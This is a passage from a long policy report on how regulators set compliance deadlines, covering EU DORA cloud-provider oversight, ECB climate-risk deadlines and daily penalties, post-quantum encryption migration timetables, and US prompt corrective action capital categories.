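Within the past three years, banks had assessed the risks of 79% of the non-compliant contracts but had audited only 39%. A bank can assess risk on its own, while an audit needs the supplier's cooperation, so the gap is consistent with suppliers being the obstacle. It does not prove this, because the ECB could not determine from the registers why contracts fell short, and nearly two-thirds of all critical contracts were with companies in the bank's own group, which should be easier to persuade.

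DORA's registers went through a trial in 2024 with 1,039 firms from across all member states (EBA, 2024). Only 6.5% of the registers that the authorities analysed passed all 116 data checks, and half of the others failed fewer than five (ESMA, 2024). Missing mandatory information accounted for 86% of the errors, according to Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach*.

The low pass rate exaggerates the problem, because the trial was voluntary and the authorities had asked only for best efforts. Supervisors need company identifiers to find out how many banks depend on one provider, though a missing identifier does not make a bank's systems less safe. Firms also had trouble in the first official round in 2025, when many found that they had no central record of their technology suppliers and that contracts were scattered among departments and subsidiaries (The Next Web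 (2026)).

Firms were also behind on their contracts. Luxembourg's financial supervisor surveyed firms in summer 2024 and found that most were still working towards compliance, with contract negotiations among their difficulties. Over 97% of responding banks had completed a gap analysis (Investment Officer, 2024), but this only lists the work that remains. As the deadline approached, banks sent suppliers late contract additions, some unrelated to resilience, and lawyers warned of a "battle of the forms" (WatersTechnology's *DORA flood pitches banks against vendors*).

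Many firms were still not ready after DORA began to apply. In a survey published in summer 2025, Deloitte (2025) found that 48% of firms considered themselves fully compliant with the rules on managing incidents, and only 25% with the rules on managing technology risk. Deloitte sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in finding that firms need it, but the firms rated themselves and had little reason to report failings they didn't have.

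Skadden's *Countdown to DORA* (2025), written by a law firm for its clients, predicted that supervisors would pursue the most significant and visible failures rather than every gap, and would make the registers their first priority.

### Why the dates were so long

About 85 months passed between the EBA's cloud recommendations and DORA's application. The Commission proposed a law after 33 months, and lawmakers negotiated it for another 27. Firms then had 25 months to comply with the final text, less than a third of the total. Even if lawmakers had halved the compliance period, the whole process would have taken about six years.

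The authorities needed legislation because guidelines could not give them power over Amazon or Microsoft. They then needed firms' registers to decide which providers to designate, and this step added ten months after DORA applied. The EBA had asked banks to keep cloud registers from 2018, but the ECB began collecting outsourcing registers annually from the large banks only in 2022. Collecting a common register earlier would probably have shortened the wait for designation, at least for banks.

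Much of the time firms needed went into revising contracts. A financial institution often has more than a thousand technology contracts and can amend one only if the other party agrees, as Deloitte Legal's *Navigating the DORA contract compliance challenge* points out. The institution must find each contract, decide whether it supports a critical function, compare it with the law and negotiate the changes. When every bank in Europe does this for the same date, large providers can offer them all standard terms, which saves time but leaves small banks little chance of negotiating better ones.

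Firms could not use all of their 25 months to prepare, because the authorities finished some of the detailed rules late. The final template for the registers appeared only in December 2024, weeks before DORA applied, although Skadden notes that the authorities pointed to the drafts they had published. The rules on subcontracting entered into force on 22 July 2025, six months after the deadline. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, firms that had amended their contracts using an earlier draft, which the Commission had rejected, might have to reopen them. American bank supervisors had made a similar mistake before 2000, when they told banks to check on their vendors but took ten months to explain how.

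### Whether waiting was cheap

The argument for long transition periods is that banks' dependence on the cloud grew slowly and visibly. Banks moved one system at a time, and a provider that suffered a failure had strong commercial reasons to prevent another. The rules also mostly stayed relevant during the delay. A right to inspect a data centre was as useful in 2025 as in 2018, so a bank that took three years to negotiate one had not wasted the effort.

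The growth was not that slow, however. The average large euro-area bank spent about €57 million on cloud services in the ECB's 2024 analysis, 13.5% more than a year earlier. If spending had grown at that rate throughout the EU's seven-year wait, it would have more than doubled before DORA applied. Spending is only a rough proxy for risk, but banks were also finding their suppliers harder to replace, which made a rule on leaving a supplier more expensive to comply with the later it came.

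An early test of the new rules came on 20 October 2025, when a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia disrupted companies around the world for about 15 hours. Amazon traced the fault to automated software that maintained the internet address of one of its databases. Two copies of the software interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other Amazon services that relied on the database also failed. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts.

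DORA had applied for nine months when the outage occurred, but the European authorities did not designate Amazon Web Services until 29 days later. The British Treasury had not designated any provider, and a parliamentary committee wrote to ask why. Under the Commission's original timetable, DORA would have applied a year earlier, and the authorities might have been overseeing Amazon for most of a year before the outage.

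Outside inspectors would probably not have prevented the outage, because even Amazon's own engineers had missed the rare timing error in its software. Supervisors could have done more by making banks find out which of their services depended on Amazon's data centres in Virginia and arrange alternatives. British banks had been required to do this kind of work since 2022, and to stay within their tolerances for disruption since March 2025. Those tolerances are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Lloyds breached its own.

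The outage therefore gives some support to the view that delay did little harm, since services returned within a day and the lateness of the designations probably made little difference. But this is more because oversight has limits than because the risk grew slowly. One short accident is also weak evidence of what would happen if a major provider were down for a week, when the years of delay would badly hurt banks without a workable exit.

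The case for long transition periods is weaker still if someone causes the failure deliberately. Amazon's software failed by accident, and its engineers were able to find and fix the fault the same day. An attacker could target the provider that most banks depend on, and could do so before the banks' contracts come up for renewal.

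## Climate risk: staged deadlines, stress tests and fines

European supervisors needed a new law before they could oversee cloud providers, but existing law already required banks to identify and manage all their material risks, so the ECB could set its own deadlines for banks to prepare for climate change. It later enforced those deadlines with penalties that grew for each day a bank was late.

Climate change can cost a bank money in two ways. A flood or drought can destroy a borrower's property or income, which supervisors call physical risk. A borrower can also lose money because governments make carbon emissions more expensive or customers switch to cleaner products, which supervisors call transition risk. Elderson reported in *You have to know your risks to manage them* (2024) that in 2019 fewer than a quarter of the banks under ECB supervision could show they had considered how climate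 and environmental damage affected their risk management.

### Stress tests with no past losses to learn from

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor describes a hypothetical recession and each bank estimates what it would lose over the next few years. Banks can base their estimates on how many borrowers defaulted in past recessions. Supervisors use the results to help decide how much capital each bank needs to absorb losses.

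A climate stress test replaces the recession in an ordinary stress test with a flood, a heatwave or a sudden rise in the price of carbon emissions. No bank has experienced a carbon price rise as steep as the ones supervisors wanted to test, so banks have no record of the defaults it would cause. Some scenarios run for 30 years, by which time most of a bank's current loans will have been repaid. Banks also lacked basic facts about their customers, such as how much a company emits or how well a mortgaged house is insulated.

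The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) therefore described the test as "a joint learning exercise" for banks and supervisors. All 104 participating banks answered a questionnaire about their methods. They also reported their income from 22 high-emission industries and the emissions of their 15 largest corporate borrowers in each. Only the 41 more advanced banks had to project losses.

Those banks worked through three paths to 2050. In the first, governments tighten climate policy early and gradually. In the second, they do nothing new until 2030 and then have to raise carbon prices sharply. In the third, they never act, and the world warms by about 3°C. Much of the damage on the third path would come after 2050, so the ECB included it by moving the damage expected between 2050 and 2080 forward to 2040 and 2050. The banks also projected losses from a three-year carbon price shock,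 a severe flood and a severe drought. The ECB set the flood and the drought on 1 January 2022 so that banks could start from their year-end accounts.

The exercise revealed more about the banks' methods than about their likely losses. Around 60% of banks had no well-integrated framework for climate stress testing. Banks reported different emissions for the same company because they had filled data gaps with different estimates. Many of their credit models barely reacted to the shocks. *ECB Climate Stress Test 2022* (2022), a summary by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, reports that one bank scored green, 36 yellow, 53 amber and 14 red.

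On average, the 22 industries accounted for more than 60% of the interest income that banks earned from non-financial companies. This share is a crude proxy for climate risk, because the industries include retail and wholesale trade, construction and real estate as well as oil refining and mining.

The 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion from the three-year carbon price shock, the flood and the drought. The ECB warned that this figure significantly understated the risk. The test covered only about a third of the banks' loans and investments, the models were rudimentary, and supervisors had not corrected the banks' figures, as they would in a normal test. The scenarios also left out a recession, and even with the carbon price shock, the EU economy grew by 7.4% over three years, compared with 10.5% without it.

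Because of these weaknesses, the ECB ruled out any direct effect on capital requirements, but it used the findings as qualitative evidence in its annual review of each bank. According to an ECB (2022) press release, that year's climate work changed the review scores of a small number of banks, and those scores influence capital requirements. Banks therefore had some financial reason to take the exercise seriously.

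The Bank of England had started a similar exercise in June 2021, the Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario, for the largest British banks and insurers. It also used three 30-year paths, with early action, late action and no further action. The results, published in May 2022, suggested that climate losses would reduce firms' annual profits by an average of 10 to 15%. The Bank said it would not use the results to set capital requirements.

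Natixis' *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management* explains that the Bank of England kept firms' balance sheets as they stood at the end of 2020, while the ECB let banks adjust theirs in the 30-year scenarios. Keeping balance sheets fixed probably exaggerates losses, because it assumes that a bank goes on lending to coal companies until 2050. But banks that are allowed to adjust may assume that they will sell their worst loans in time and find buyers for them.

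Both authorities kept the exercise separate from capital requirements, which gave banks less reason to submit flattering estimates and avoided making them raise money based on numbers that nobody trusted. But a poor result would not by itself force a bank to improve, so the ECB needed another source of pressure.

### From a guide to three dates

The ECB had published a non-binding guide in November 2020 that explained how it expected banks to include climate-related and environmental risks in their strategy, governance and decisions about capital.

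Early in 2021 the ECB asked banks to compare their practices with the guide and to send in plans for improvement. Banks reported that 90% of their practices met the expectations only partly or not at all, although half of the banks already accepted that the risks were material. *2022 thematic review*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that no bank was close to full alignment and that the quality of the plans varied.

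In 2022 the ECB itself reviewed practices at 107 large banks and 79 smaller ones supervised by national authorities. It found that 96% had gaps in how they identified climate risks, and that most were still taking a wait-and-see approach. Some had made long-term climate commitments but set no interim limits on their lending, or set limits too loose to affect their business.

Two years of guidance and self-assessment had therefore left most banks well short of the expectations. On 2 November 2022 the ECB announced deadlines. Each bank received its own timetable in a letter, and the ECB allowed exceptions in individual cases, but it expected every bank to meet at least these milestones:

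| Latest date | What the bank should have done |
|---|---|
| End of March 2023 | Classified its climate and environmental risks and fully assessed their effect on its business (a "materiality assessment") |
| End of 2023 | Included the risks in its strategy, governance and risk management |
| End of 2024 | Met all remaining expectations, including the use of climate risk in stress tests and in its internal assessment of how much capital it needs |

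Each step depended on the one before. A bank that has not worked out which of its mortgages are on flood plains cannot set a sensible limit on such lending or estimate the capital it needs to cover them. Banks could also complete the assessment within five months, so the ECB learned 21 months before the final date which banks were behind.

American supervisors set their Year 2000 milestones by counting back from a known date. The ECB had no such date, so it based its deadlines partly on what banks had called reasonable in their self-assessments. This made it harder for banks to complain that the timetable was impossible. It also rewarded any bank that had asked for more time than it needed, although the ECB could compare each bank's answer with those of its peers.

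### Missed dates and daily penalties

The ECB has not said exactly how many banks missed each date, but it has reported how many binding decisions followed. It issued 28 after the March 2023 date, 22 of which provided for daily penalties, according to *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks* (Elderson, 2025). If each decision went to a different bank, the 28 decisions covered roughly a quarter of the large banks in the 2022 review. Nine more banks received decisions after the end of 2023, all with possible penalties. The ECB issued one further decision of this kind in 2025, according to its annual report on supervision.

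These counts understate how many banks fell short, because the ECB reserved binding decisions for banks that lacked what it called "foundational elements" and left other shortfalls to ordinary supervision. The 2022 timetable went much further and asked every bank to fully integrate climate risk into its internal capital assessment by the end of 2024. In July 2025 Elderson wrote that three-quarters of banks still did not cover all their material climate and nature risks in that assessment.

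A binding decision gave a bank a new deadline. If the bank missed that one too, it owed a periodic penalty payment for each day it remained in breach. This penalty is meant to end a breach, whereas an ordinary fine punishes one that has already happened, so a late bank can stop the charge by finishing the work. EU law caps the charge at 5% of a bank's average daily turnover and lets it run for no more than six months, so a bank can lose at most about 2.5% of a year's turnover. Within that limit, the ECB considers the seriousness and length of the breach and the size of the bank.

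The ECB has announced two such penalties for climate risk, both for late materiality assessments. The first was against the Spanish bank ABANCA (ECB, 2025) and the second against the French bank Crédit Agricole (ECB, 2026).

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| General date for the assessment | End of March 2023 | End of March 2023 |
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
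| New deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Days in breach | 65 | 75 |
| Penalty announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Amount | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average per day | About €2,900 | About €100,700 |

The penalties were small for the banks. Crédit Agricole S.A. had revenue of about €27 billion in 2024, so it took in the amount of its penalty in less than three hours. Yet the ECB says that in the vast majority of cases banks complied with their binding decisions ahead of the deadline. The prospect of a larger penalty or the embarrassment of a public one may have persuaded them. Some would no doubt have finished by then without any threat, since they were already late and had presumably been working on it.

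Banks' practices improved during these years. By Elderson's figures, the share of banks with no climate risk practices fell from 25% in 2022 to 5% at the end of 2024, and the share with leading practices rose from 3% to 56%. The 56% is generous, because the ECB gave a bank the top grade even if it used a leading practice for only some of its loans. *From charting the course to staying the course* (Elderson, 2025), a speech to the industry, gives examples of remaining gaps, including banks that consider energy efficiency and other transition risks when they value mortgaged property but ignore floods.

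### Whether the dates ran ahead of the data

Crédit Agricole objected to its penalty. According to the news report *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures*, the bank said that climate risk was immaterial at group level and that it had missed the deadline because answering in the detail the ECB wanted "required extensive work".

The first part of this objection is weak, because a bank shows that a risk is immaterial by doing a materiality assessment. The bank may be right about its exposure, and the ECB's announcement does not show otherwise. But a supervisor can't accept that the risk is immaterial until the bank has finished the assessment.

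The second part is stronger, and the ECB had conceded much of it in 2022. In its stress test report that year, it acknowledged that EU countries had no common rules for energy performance certificates, and that companies did not have to disclose emissions consistently, especially those of their suppliers and customers. Banks could ask borrowers for this information but could not make them collect it. An EU law on corporate sustainability reporting was meant to close part of the gap. By 2025, however, the Commission was proposing to exempt many companies from it, and Elderson warned that excluding too many would deprive banks of comparable data. Banks therefore had fixed deadlines for work that depended on other companies' disclosures, while the timetable and scope of those disclosures were still changing.

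The ECB answered that at least one bank had already fulfilled each of its expectations. Elderson took this as proof that the demands were "doable". It shows that no single expectation was impossible, but not that any bank had met them all. One bank may have excelled at measuring flood risk and another at setting lending limits. A large bank's success also doesn't prove that a small one could afford the same work.

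The ECB's position was stronger on the first milestone. Banks could use estimates in a materiality assessment and improve it later, and most had an adequate one by March 2023. The banks that received binding decisions also got more time. Crédit Agricole's second deadline came 14 months after its first, and the ECB's expectations had been public since 2020. The objection is stronger for the 2024 milestone, which required banks to turn the same uncertain data into an amount of capital. The ECB seems to have recognised this, since it punished no bank for imprecise capital figures.

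### Britain's single date and the American withdrawal

British supervisors started earlier and relied on one main deadline. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its expectations on climate risk in April 2019. It gave firms until that October to draw up an initial plan and make a senior manager responsible for the risk. In July 2020 it told them to have "fully embedded" their approaches by the end of 2021.

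The PRA did not break that work into dated steps it could check, and firms could reasonably disagree about what full embedding meant. In October 2022, ten months after the deadline, it wrote to chief executives that firms had progressed, but unevenly, and that all had more to do. It responded with feedback and further supervision, whereas the ECB was preparing binding decisions.

In December 2025 the PRA replaced the 2019 statement with a more detailed one. Firms had six months, until 3 June 2026, to review where they fell short and plan how to close the gaps. The PRA did not set another common date for firms to finish embedding its expectations. This is more realistic for firms of very different sizes, but the PRA has again asked first for a plan, as it did in 2019. It will have to check thousands of separate plans or choose which ones to leave unchecked.

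The British and European results are hard to compare, because the two authorities measured progress differently and the ECB set its dates later, when methods had improved. The clearest difference is that the ECB could identify its slowest banks from a specific document due in March 2023, while the PRA had to judge whether a bank's whole approach was mature enough.

American agencies have largely abandoned the effort. In October 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued climate risk principles for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The agencies withdrew the principles two years later, saying that existing standards already required banks to manage all material risks. CeFPro, which runs conferences for risk managers, says the retreat came amid political pressure. Because the principles were guidance without deadlines, the agencies could drop them quickly and no bank had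 to account for unfinished work.

The ECB has also reduced its special attention to climate risk, though for a different stated reason. In 2025 it ended the programme that had begun with the 2020 guide and moved the subject into routine supervision, saying that banks now had the basic structures in place. In August 2026 the ECB's *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* announced a wider review of its outstanding demands on banks. According to Starling Insights, a publication on bank supervision, supervisors were to start sorting these demands by severity, age and relevance in October 2026, and to drop or simplify those with little effect. Supervisors could keep or drop demands about unfinished climate work, depending on how serious they judge it to be.

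### How much of this suits a faster risk

The early assessment would work for almost any new technology risk. It costs banks relatively little, and it shows the supervisor which banks need attention before the expensive work is due. The ECB also asked banks to build the ability to assess climate risk without telling them what answer to reach. That proved sensible because estimates changed greatly. Elderson noted in 2025 that the latest projections of potential global output losses were three times as high as those of a few years earlier. Banks with a working method could put the new figures into it, but they would have had to start again if they had only met a fixed loss limit.

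However, an assessment of a faster-moving risk would need frequent updates. A list of a bank's exploitable software flaws can be out of date the week after someone releases a better AI model, whereas a list of mortgages on flood plains is still mostly correct a year later.

The ECB's escalation would be much too slow for AI risks. Its first climate penalty came five years after its guide, though this overstates the delay, because ABANCA had fixed its assessment more than a year before the ECB announced the amount, and the threat of a penalty mattered more than the date of payment. The binding decisions that threatened penalties also came late, reaching ABANCA and Crédit Agricole eight and ten months after the date for the first milestone and giving them about four months to comply. AI models can become far better at breaking into company networks in that time.

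Elderson would dispute that climate risk is slow. He has pointed to scenarios in which extreme weather puts up to 5% of euro-area output at risk within five years. A flood can ruin borrowers overnight, but the chance of one changed little in the 65 days that ABANCA was late, and no adversary was looking for the banks with the weakest assessments.

A supervisor facing a faster risk could shorten the process by attaching a binding deadline and a daily penalty to its first demand, if the law already imposes a duty it can enforce. But it would lose much of what the ECB gained by going slowly. The ECB learned what banks could do from the self-assessments, the stress test and the 2022 review, which took almost two years, before it threatened penalties. It could let banks make mistakes without consequences during that time because the hazard was barely changing. If a hazard doubles in a few months,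 the supervisor has to learn what firms can do while the first deadline is already in force, and correct its demand as it learns.

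## Quantum computers and encryption: dates set for a capability not yet here

Governments have also set deadlines for a hazard that, unlike the climate risks the ECB addressed, does not exist yet: a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption that protects most bank communications. Most of the official timetables end in 2035, although nobody knows whether such a computer will arrive before then.

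### How a quantum computer would break encryption

When a customer opens a banking app, the phone and the bank's server must agree on a secret key over a network that strangers can read. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main methods, a computer multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who could recover the primes could work out the private key, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a useful time. The other main method, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different calculation that is similarly hard to reverse.

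In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor worked out how a quantum computer could reverse both. For RSA, Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method can use the remainders left when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern is four steps long. Half of four is two, and 7 to the second power is 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5.

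The pattern for a real RSA key is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold a combination of a vast number of powers in its qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. It then makes the wrong pattern lengths cancel out, as overlapping waves can, so that a measurement probably reveals the right length.

An attacker can record an encrypted connection now, including the messages that set up the key, and store the recording until a quantum computer can recover the key. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects classified networks, believes adversaries are already doing this. Installing better encryption later cannot protect recordings that have already been made. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a payment instruction, are less urgent because an attacker cannot forge them until such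 a computer exists.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the timing problem to an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the number of years until a machine can break it. If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect all the data, because the bank will keep sending data under the old encryption until year y, and the last of that data must stay secret for another x years.

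Suppose a bank starts work at the beginning of 2027 and needs eight years, and that the machine arrives at the beginning of 2037, so that z is 10. The result depends on what the bank is protecting:

| What the bank protects | x | y | x + y | Result if z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage files | 10 | 8 | 18 | Last files exposed for 8 years |
| Card numbers | 3 | 8 | 11 | Last numbers exposed for 1 year |
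| Signatures on payments | 0 | 8 | 8 | Safe, with 2 years to spare |

Even if the bank replaced its encryption overnight in January 2027, it would protect the mortgage files only just in time. If the quantum computer arrived in 2032 instead, criminals could also forge payment instructions for three years before the bank finished the replacement.

Eight years is an assumption, but not an especially pessimistic one. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The weakest term is z, which is always a guess. The inequality also treats the migration as a single event, but a bank can first move the data that must stay secret longest, which shortens y for that data.

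### The official dates

Most official timetables use interim milestones to put the most sensitive systems first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final timetable in October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). NIST will "deprecate" RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, so organisations may still use them but must accept the risk. This applies to every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the shorter keys at that point. After 2035, NIST will disallow the old methods (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

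| Authority | Dates | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Old methods deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 | Federal agencies must follow; others may |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Most important systems: keys by 2030, signatures by 2031. Everything by 2035 | Binds federal agencies |
| NSA | New purchases from 1 January 2027; full adoption by 2035 | Binds national security systems |
| EU member states' roadmap, June 2025 | First steps by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, as much of the rest as feasible by 2035 | Advice |
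| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Assessment and plans by 2028, priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 | Advice |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group, for the financial sector | Highest-priority systems around 2031, everything by 2035 | Advice |

The NSA announced its requirements in September 2022. The final date comes from Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022), the rule on new purchases from CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026), and the British dates from Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).

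None of these dates directly binds private banks. NIST (2026) describes its report as a timetable for federal agencies and a resource for everyone else, though software companies that sell to the government will probably build their products around it. The Star's *Europol body* (2025) reports that a forum of banks and central banks set up by Europol, the EU police agency, thought new regulation unnecessary because EU law already requires firms to protect data. The detailed rules under DORA also require banks to plan for changing their encryption as code-breaking improves, but they set no date for doing so.

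### Why authorities did not wait for the machine

Authorities could have made the duty start when someone demonstrated a code-breaking machine, but that would have given firms no warning. In the example above, the demonstration would come in 2037 and the bank would finish its work in 2045. For those eight years, attackers with such a machine could read new messages, forge payments and open the files they had stored.

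In principle, a government could have set an earlier trigger by tracking a proxy, such as the number of qubits in the largest machine, and starting the compliance period well before the danger point. But estimates of the danger point have fallen steeply. Qubits are error-prone, so a useful machine needs many extra ones to correct mistakes. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, cut the estimate to fewer than one million qubits and less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers calculated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common elliptic curve, a different target from RSA, in minutes.

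These designs exist only on paper, and Google's Willow chip of December 2024 had 105 qubits. Yet the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell by a factor of 20, mainly because researchers found better methods. If a government had cautiously set its trigger in 2019 at five million qubits, a quarter of the estimated requirement, that trigger would have been more than five times the estimate by 2025.

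A trigger also needs someone to announce that the capability exists, and an intelligence service with a code-breaking machine would have good reason to keep it secret. A similar problem arose in December 2026 with AI rather than a quantum computer. The NSA and two other US bodies disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not name the methods affected.

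Specialists had to infer the NSA's reasons from the list of algorithms in its guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less confident, because the NSA had recommended the same alternatives before. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. If a bank's duties had taken effect when someone broke elliptic-curve cryptography, the bank could not have known whether they applied yet.

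The episode also means that z in Mosca's inequality has to be read as the years until any effective attack, since a mathematical discovery that works on ordinary computers could come before the quantum machine.

### The cost of moving early

An organisation that replaces its encryption early may choose a method that later fails. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. A bank that had already installed it would have paid for encryption that did not protect its data. That year, the NSA told operators to wait for finished standards before using the new methods. NIST's lead mathematician on the project welcomed this advice.

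That objection became much weaker in August 2024, when NIST published its first three finished standards, but it still applies in part. Two of the three rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-assisted results that it said "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but had no practical consequences for today's systems. The NCSC agreed that the work posed no practical threat, given the computing power an attack would need. Still, a bank that adopts a lattice-based standard now may have to switch again later.

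Banks can limit that risk by running an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. The NCSC also recommends building systems that let banks swap algorithms without a full redesign. Much of the early work remains useful because a bank needs to know where it uses encryption, whichever standard it ends up using. The objection is strongest for hardware whose encryption can't be updated, but the NSA warns that buying such equipment without quantum-resistant protection could also mean replacing it at great cost.

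Waiting could also make the migration more expensive. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a compressed migration could cost the world's banks $25 billion, against about $12 billion for an orderly one, according to Arnold, Foy and colleagues (2026), in a Financial Times report that Al Bayan published in Arabic. The firm sells advice on such projects, so its figures need some caution, but it is plausible that rushing would cost more. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears an upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 project without its years of planning and testing. Both points favour an early start, which gives banks time to test, more than an early final date.

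### Whether the dates moved

Forecasts now put the machine's arrival sooner. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) cites experts who thought it might arrive in 10 to 20 years, and the Europol forum expected it in 10 to 15. In September 2026 Elderson said that quantum computing could be widely available by 2030, according to Jornal Económico's *BCE adverte que o risco quântico para a criptografia é uma realidade* (2026). These forecasts come from different people, and Elderson was describing a possibility, so they do not measure a trend precisely.

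Two large technology companies responded to the new technical estimates within months. In March 2026 Google set a 2029 deadline for its migration to post-quantum cryptography, citing the estimates and progress in hardware and error correction. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, set the same deadline in April. Both companies control much of the software they need to change, whereas a bank has to wait for its suppliers.

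Governments moved their intermediate dates first. President Biden's 2022 policy aimed for 2035. President Trump's June 2026 order kept that year for the migration as a whole but added the 2030 and 2031 dates for the most important systems. NIST's October report, published 17 months after Gidney's estimate, also kept 2035.

The AI discoveries had a faster effect. On 3 December, just over five weeks after publishing its final timetable, NIST (2026) promised a more aggressive one soon, Soghoian reports. The NSA told operators of national security systems to accelerate immediately, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's push, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

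British authorities asked for speed without changing the dates. The NCSC's chief technology officer called the dates sufficient but subject to review. On 2 December the Bank of England told lenders to move as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). A bank cannot tell from these two messages when its supervisor will consider it late.

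Supervisors have a reason for this ambiguity. People familiar with the matter told Arnold and colleagues that central banks and regulators fear earlier target dates would cause panic. The public would see an earlier date as a sign that the danger has grown, so an authority may hesitate to change a published date even when the evidence justifies it. Scheduled reviews would reduce this problem because people would expect adjustments.

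The ECB has not yet set banks a date. In her July 2026 letter on AI-enabled attacks, Buch wrote that adopting the new cryptography "must start now" and promised a separate letter on quantum risk "in due course". Five months later the ECB was still preparing it. According to Arnold and colleagues, the ECB will use the letter to press the largest euro-area banks to work faster and to ask about their progress.

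Many banks probably have little progress to report. An EBA survey of 85 EU banks in 2026 found that only 8% had an operational roadmap for migrating to quantum-resistant encryption. Hong Kong's monetary authority gave its banks an initial readiness score of 2.3 out of 10 and found that half had no formal plan. For banks at this stage, an early deadline for completing an inventory of their encryption would matter more than moving the final deadline from 2035 to 2032, and supervisors could check the inventory within a year or two.

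## Prompt corrective action: duties triggered by a bank's capital ratio

Governments set dates for new encryption partly because nobody could measure how close a code-breaking machine was. American bank supervisors, by contrast, can measure a bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. Since 1992, supervisors have applied a law known as prompt corrective action, which obliges a bank and its supervisor to act whenever the bank's capital falls below set ratios.

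### The losses behind the 1991 law

In the 1970s American thrifts mostly made long mortgages at fixed rates and funded them with deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their mortgages, and some soon owed more than their assets were worth. Supervisors let many of them stay open in the hope that rates would fall, a practice known as forbearance. The owners of an insolvent thrift then had good reason to gamble, because they would keep any profit while the deposit insurer paid for the losses. More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995, at a cost to taxpayers of about $124 billion.

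Supervisors of ordinary banks were lenient too. In April 1991 the GAO reported on 72 banks that had struggled to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Supervisors had many sanctions available but preferred to work informally with bankers. The GAO judged that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases.

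Congress responded that December by making some sanctions compulsory. The GAO had also complained that supervisors concentrated on capital and neglected the bad loans, weak earnings and poor management that depleted it. It wanted "tripwires" tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress nevertheless made capital the main trigger in section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and left other weaknesses to section 39, which supervisors later used for their year 2000 standards.

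### The categories and their time limits

The law sorts banks into five categories. The current ratios for national banks appear in eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), part of the government's online rulebook:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
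| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which a business loan counts for more than a government bond. Common equity is the strictest definition of capital, and total capital is the loosest. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by all assets, without weighting them by risk. A bank that fails any one of the tests for adequate capital is undercapitalised.

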